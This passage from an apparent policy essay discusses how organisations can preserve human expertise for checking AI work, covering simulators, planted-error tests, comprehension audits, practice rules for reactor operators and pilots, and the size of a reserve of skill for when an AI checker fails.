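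Gan's test on US survey data found no effect on workers aged 22 to 30 compared with those aged 35 to 64. It would probably have detected an effect of about 0.8 percentage points on the share who had jobs. But about 98% of the sample had jobs, and the survey doesn't record what they would otherwise have been doing. A graduate who couldn't find work as an analyst and took a job in a shop counts as employed, even though one fewer person is on the way to becoming a senior analyst.

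None of these studies shows a decline in the number of people who can evaluate work, and it's too early for them to show one. If becoming senior takes ten years, hiring fewer beginners in 2024 would mean fewer senior people in 2034. The studies also can't show whether those experts would still be useful by then. A company might hire fewer beginners because it expects, perhaps correctly, to need fewer evaluators.

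### Practice by design

Gan and Gan point out that keeping people able to check work doesn't require keeping every task through which they learned. If ordinary work no longer trains beginners, simulations and exercises could replace some of those tasks. They cite McGaghie and colleagues, who reported in 2011 that simulation with deliberate practice (repeated exercises with feedback) taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training did. It is less certain whether exercises can also cover the range of cases that doctors meet in ordinary work, and the answer probably varies from task to task.

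Trainees don't always learn well from ordinary work. A junior radiologist may wait months to learn whether a suspicious spot was cancer, or never find out. A hospital could instead give the radiologist 1,000 old scans with known outcomes and reveal the answer after each one. The trainee would get more feedback in a few weeks than in a long stretch of normal work, and no patient's care would depend on the trainee's readings.

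AI can supply exercises too. *Virtual Dosimetrists* (Gay, Netherton and colleagues, 2025) presents a "flight simulator" for people who review radiotherapy plans, which set out how much radiation each part of the body should receive. The simulator generates flawed plans, and trainees ask for improvements in ordinary language, as they would ask the specialist who drew up the plan. They can practise evaluating far more bad plans than a well-run clinic would produce. The paper describes the simulated doses as accurate, but that doesn't show that the exercises make trainees better at reviewing real plans.

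MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about Catalini's work, suggests that practice with AI could compress years of experience into months. That may be true where the computer has the right answer. But the AI tutor in Bastani's experiment more than doubled practice scores without improving exam results. And, as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Experts also have to design the exercises and keep them up to date, so a profession that trained entirely on simulators would still need some people who knew the real work.

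Other designed practice can be part of the job itself. According to Singh and colleagues, Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI. This slows the work a little, but it makes employees think about the problem before they see an answer.

Planting known mistakes in an AI's work can train reviewers as well as test them. In the earlier table, reviewers who learned only from failures had to work on 91% of cases when the AI failed 1% of the time. If the company planted enough mistakes to bring the total to 10% of cases, and reviewers learned as much from those as from real ones, the share would fall to 50%. This works only if the company tells reviewers what they missed and removes the planted mistakes before anyone uses the work.

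A test with planted mistakes measures only how well a reviewer catches the kinds of mistakes someone chose to plant. Tests also have to be large. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could distinguish a reviewer who catches half the errors from one who catches 90%. It couldn't reliably detect the skill that one reviewer loses in a single period. A company that wanted early warning of this loss would have to pool results from many reviewers or compare tests taken further apart.

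*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing understanding directly at AI companies, where AI writes most of the new code. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and question the people responsible for it without letting them use AI. They would need to deeply understand the design and how the code behaves, and to know the findings well. They wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does if nobody in the industry could.

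If they failed, they would have to stop developing that piece of work until they could explain it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people more attentive, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

The proposal is untested, and it would measure something narrower than the ability to evaluate, because people can explain how code is meant to work and still miss a bug in it. A team also passes if its members collectively understand everything important, so a team with one veteran who understood the work could pass every audit until the veteran retired. To make sure the team had successors, auditors would have to question the junior members separately.

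### Rules that require practice

Some regulators already require people to keep in practice. Gan and Gan describe the rules for US nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. That is 56 or 60 hours, a little over a tenth of a full-time job. Those who fall short must do 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary.

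The emergencies are an important part of the rule because an operator could complete seven uneventful shifts and learn little about faults, as Bainbridge warned. US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and three landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This requirement ensures some recent experience, but it doesn't directly test the thinking skills that seem to fade faster than manual control.

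Encouraging practice without measuring it has worked less well. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to tell how often they did.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets the oversight rules described earlier, and Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require any particular amount of practice, and neither article specifies how these people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to test whether they could manage without it.

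The right kind of practice depends on what the overseer has to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between taking over when AI fails, spotting its errors, and working with it to get better results than either could alone. A hospital that wants doctors to take over needs them to practise whole cases without AI. If it only wants them to spot errors, they may learn more by reviewing AI's work and hearing what they missed. Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules for people who check AI, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests and a supervised return for anyone who falls behind. They would base the minimum on the share of errors that people need to catch rather than on hours.

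### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation that plans to retrain people after its AI checker fails will be short of skill until the training takes effect. Gan and Gan show how much skill it needs before the failure. Suppose staff need a skill of 1 to catch enough errors without the checker, skill fades by 10% per period, and training that starts when the checker fails takes four periods to help. Staff then have to make four rounds of decisions with the skill they already have.

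| Round of decisions after the failure | Skill, starting from 1 | Skill, starting from 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| Second | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Third | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Fourth | 0.729 | 1.000 |

The starting stock has to be

skill needed / (share that survives each period)^(periods before training helps − 1),

which here is 1/0.9³, or 1.372. If training took eight periods to help instead of four, the organisation would need to start with 2.09. In terms of the detection model described earlier, a team that must still catch half of all errors in the fourth round would have to be able to catch about 60% in the first.

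The organisation may need less than this. Staff who check work by hand during the failure are practising, so their skill may not fade. People already in training may qualify in time. An organisation that can safely postpone its decisions or use a second checker may need no human reserve. The calculation matters most where decisions can't wait and training takes years, as in much of medicine.

Keeping a reserve of skill may cost little compared with what a good checker saves. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of always having enough skill to catch half of the errors without the checker. In their illustration, this adds nothing for organisations with the two weaker checkers, which would keep that much skill anyway. It adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker, counting both training and the harm from missed errors. That organisation's costs are still about a third lower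 than those of the organisation with the middle checker, but it has no reason to keep the reserve if it cares only about its average costs.

### What successors would want

Much of the benefit of maintaining skill would go to people who are too young to have a say in the decision or not yet born. They will inherit AI systems and the standards those systems use to judge work. The case for preserving skill is that they may want to check the systems or change the standards.

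People need to know something about why a standard exists to change it well. Anyone can see that a health test for Japan shouldn't require Brazilian emergency numbers, because everyone knows what an ambulance is for. But if a hospital's AI follows a rule about drug doses and nobody remembers what the rule protects against, later doctors can keep or drop it but can't sensibly revise it. They could ask the AI for the reason, but they would have no independent way to tell whether the answer was right.

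It is also easier for a later generation to stop teaching a skill than to rebuild a lost one without teachers. Rebuilding it could take much longer than the four periods in the reserve example, so there is reason to keep a skill going while it's still unclear whether anyone will need it. This argument is weaker for skills that people could relearn quickly from books or from AI they had good reason to trust.

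The argument against training new evaluators is that the next generation may have tools that check AI better than any human expert could. Someone who has a proof checker that is itself proved correct can rely on a theorem it verifies without knowing any number theory. If other fields develop equally good checks, people will have spent years learning to guard against failures that the checks would have caught. The money spent on their training could have paid for hospitals, research, or a second, independent checker.

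The successors would also have to do the practising. A young radiologist who had to read nine scans in ten without AI would spend a career preparing for a failure that might never come. If the AI were better at reading scans, some patients would get worse care. The radiologist and the patients might both decline if asked in advance.

What later generations are owed also depends on what counts as a loss to them. Ide adds up the incomes of present and future generations, giving less weight to later ones. By that measure, a skill matters only for the income it produces, and a generation that was rich but couldn't change its own institutions would have lost nothing. Someone who thinks people should be able to govern themselves would count that inability as a serious loss, even if AI governed well.

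Both sides' arguments are compatible with only some people continuing to practise. A profession could pay a small group to keep doing the work by hand, teach it and test the checkers. This would be much cheaper than preserving every junior job. But if the group were too small, its members might all share the same blind spot, and nobody outside the group could tell.

Experts have knowledge worth passing on whether their successors want to learn the work or would rather rely on AI, including old cases with known outcomes, records of how past systems failed, the reasons behind each standard, and the objections of experts who disagreed. Successors could use the old cases to practise the work or to test the AI. Experts can leave a much better record while they still do some of the work themselves and remember why they do it that way.
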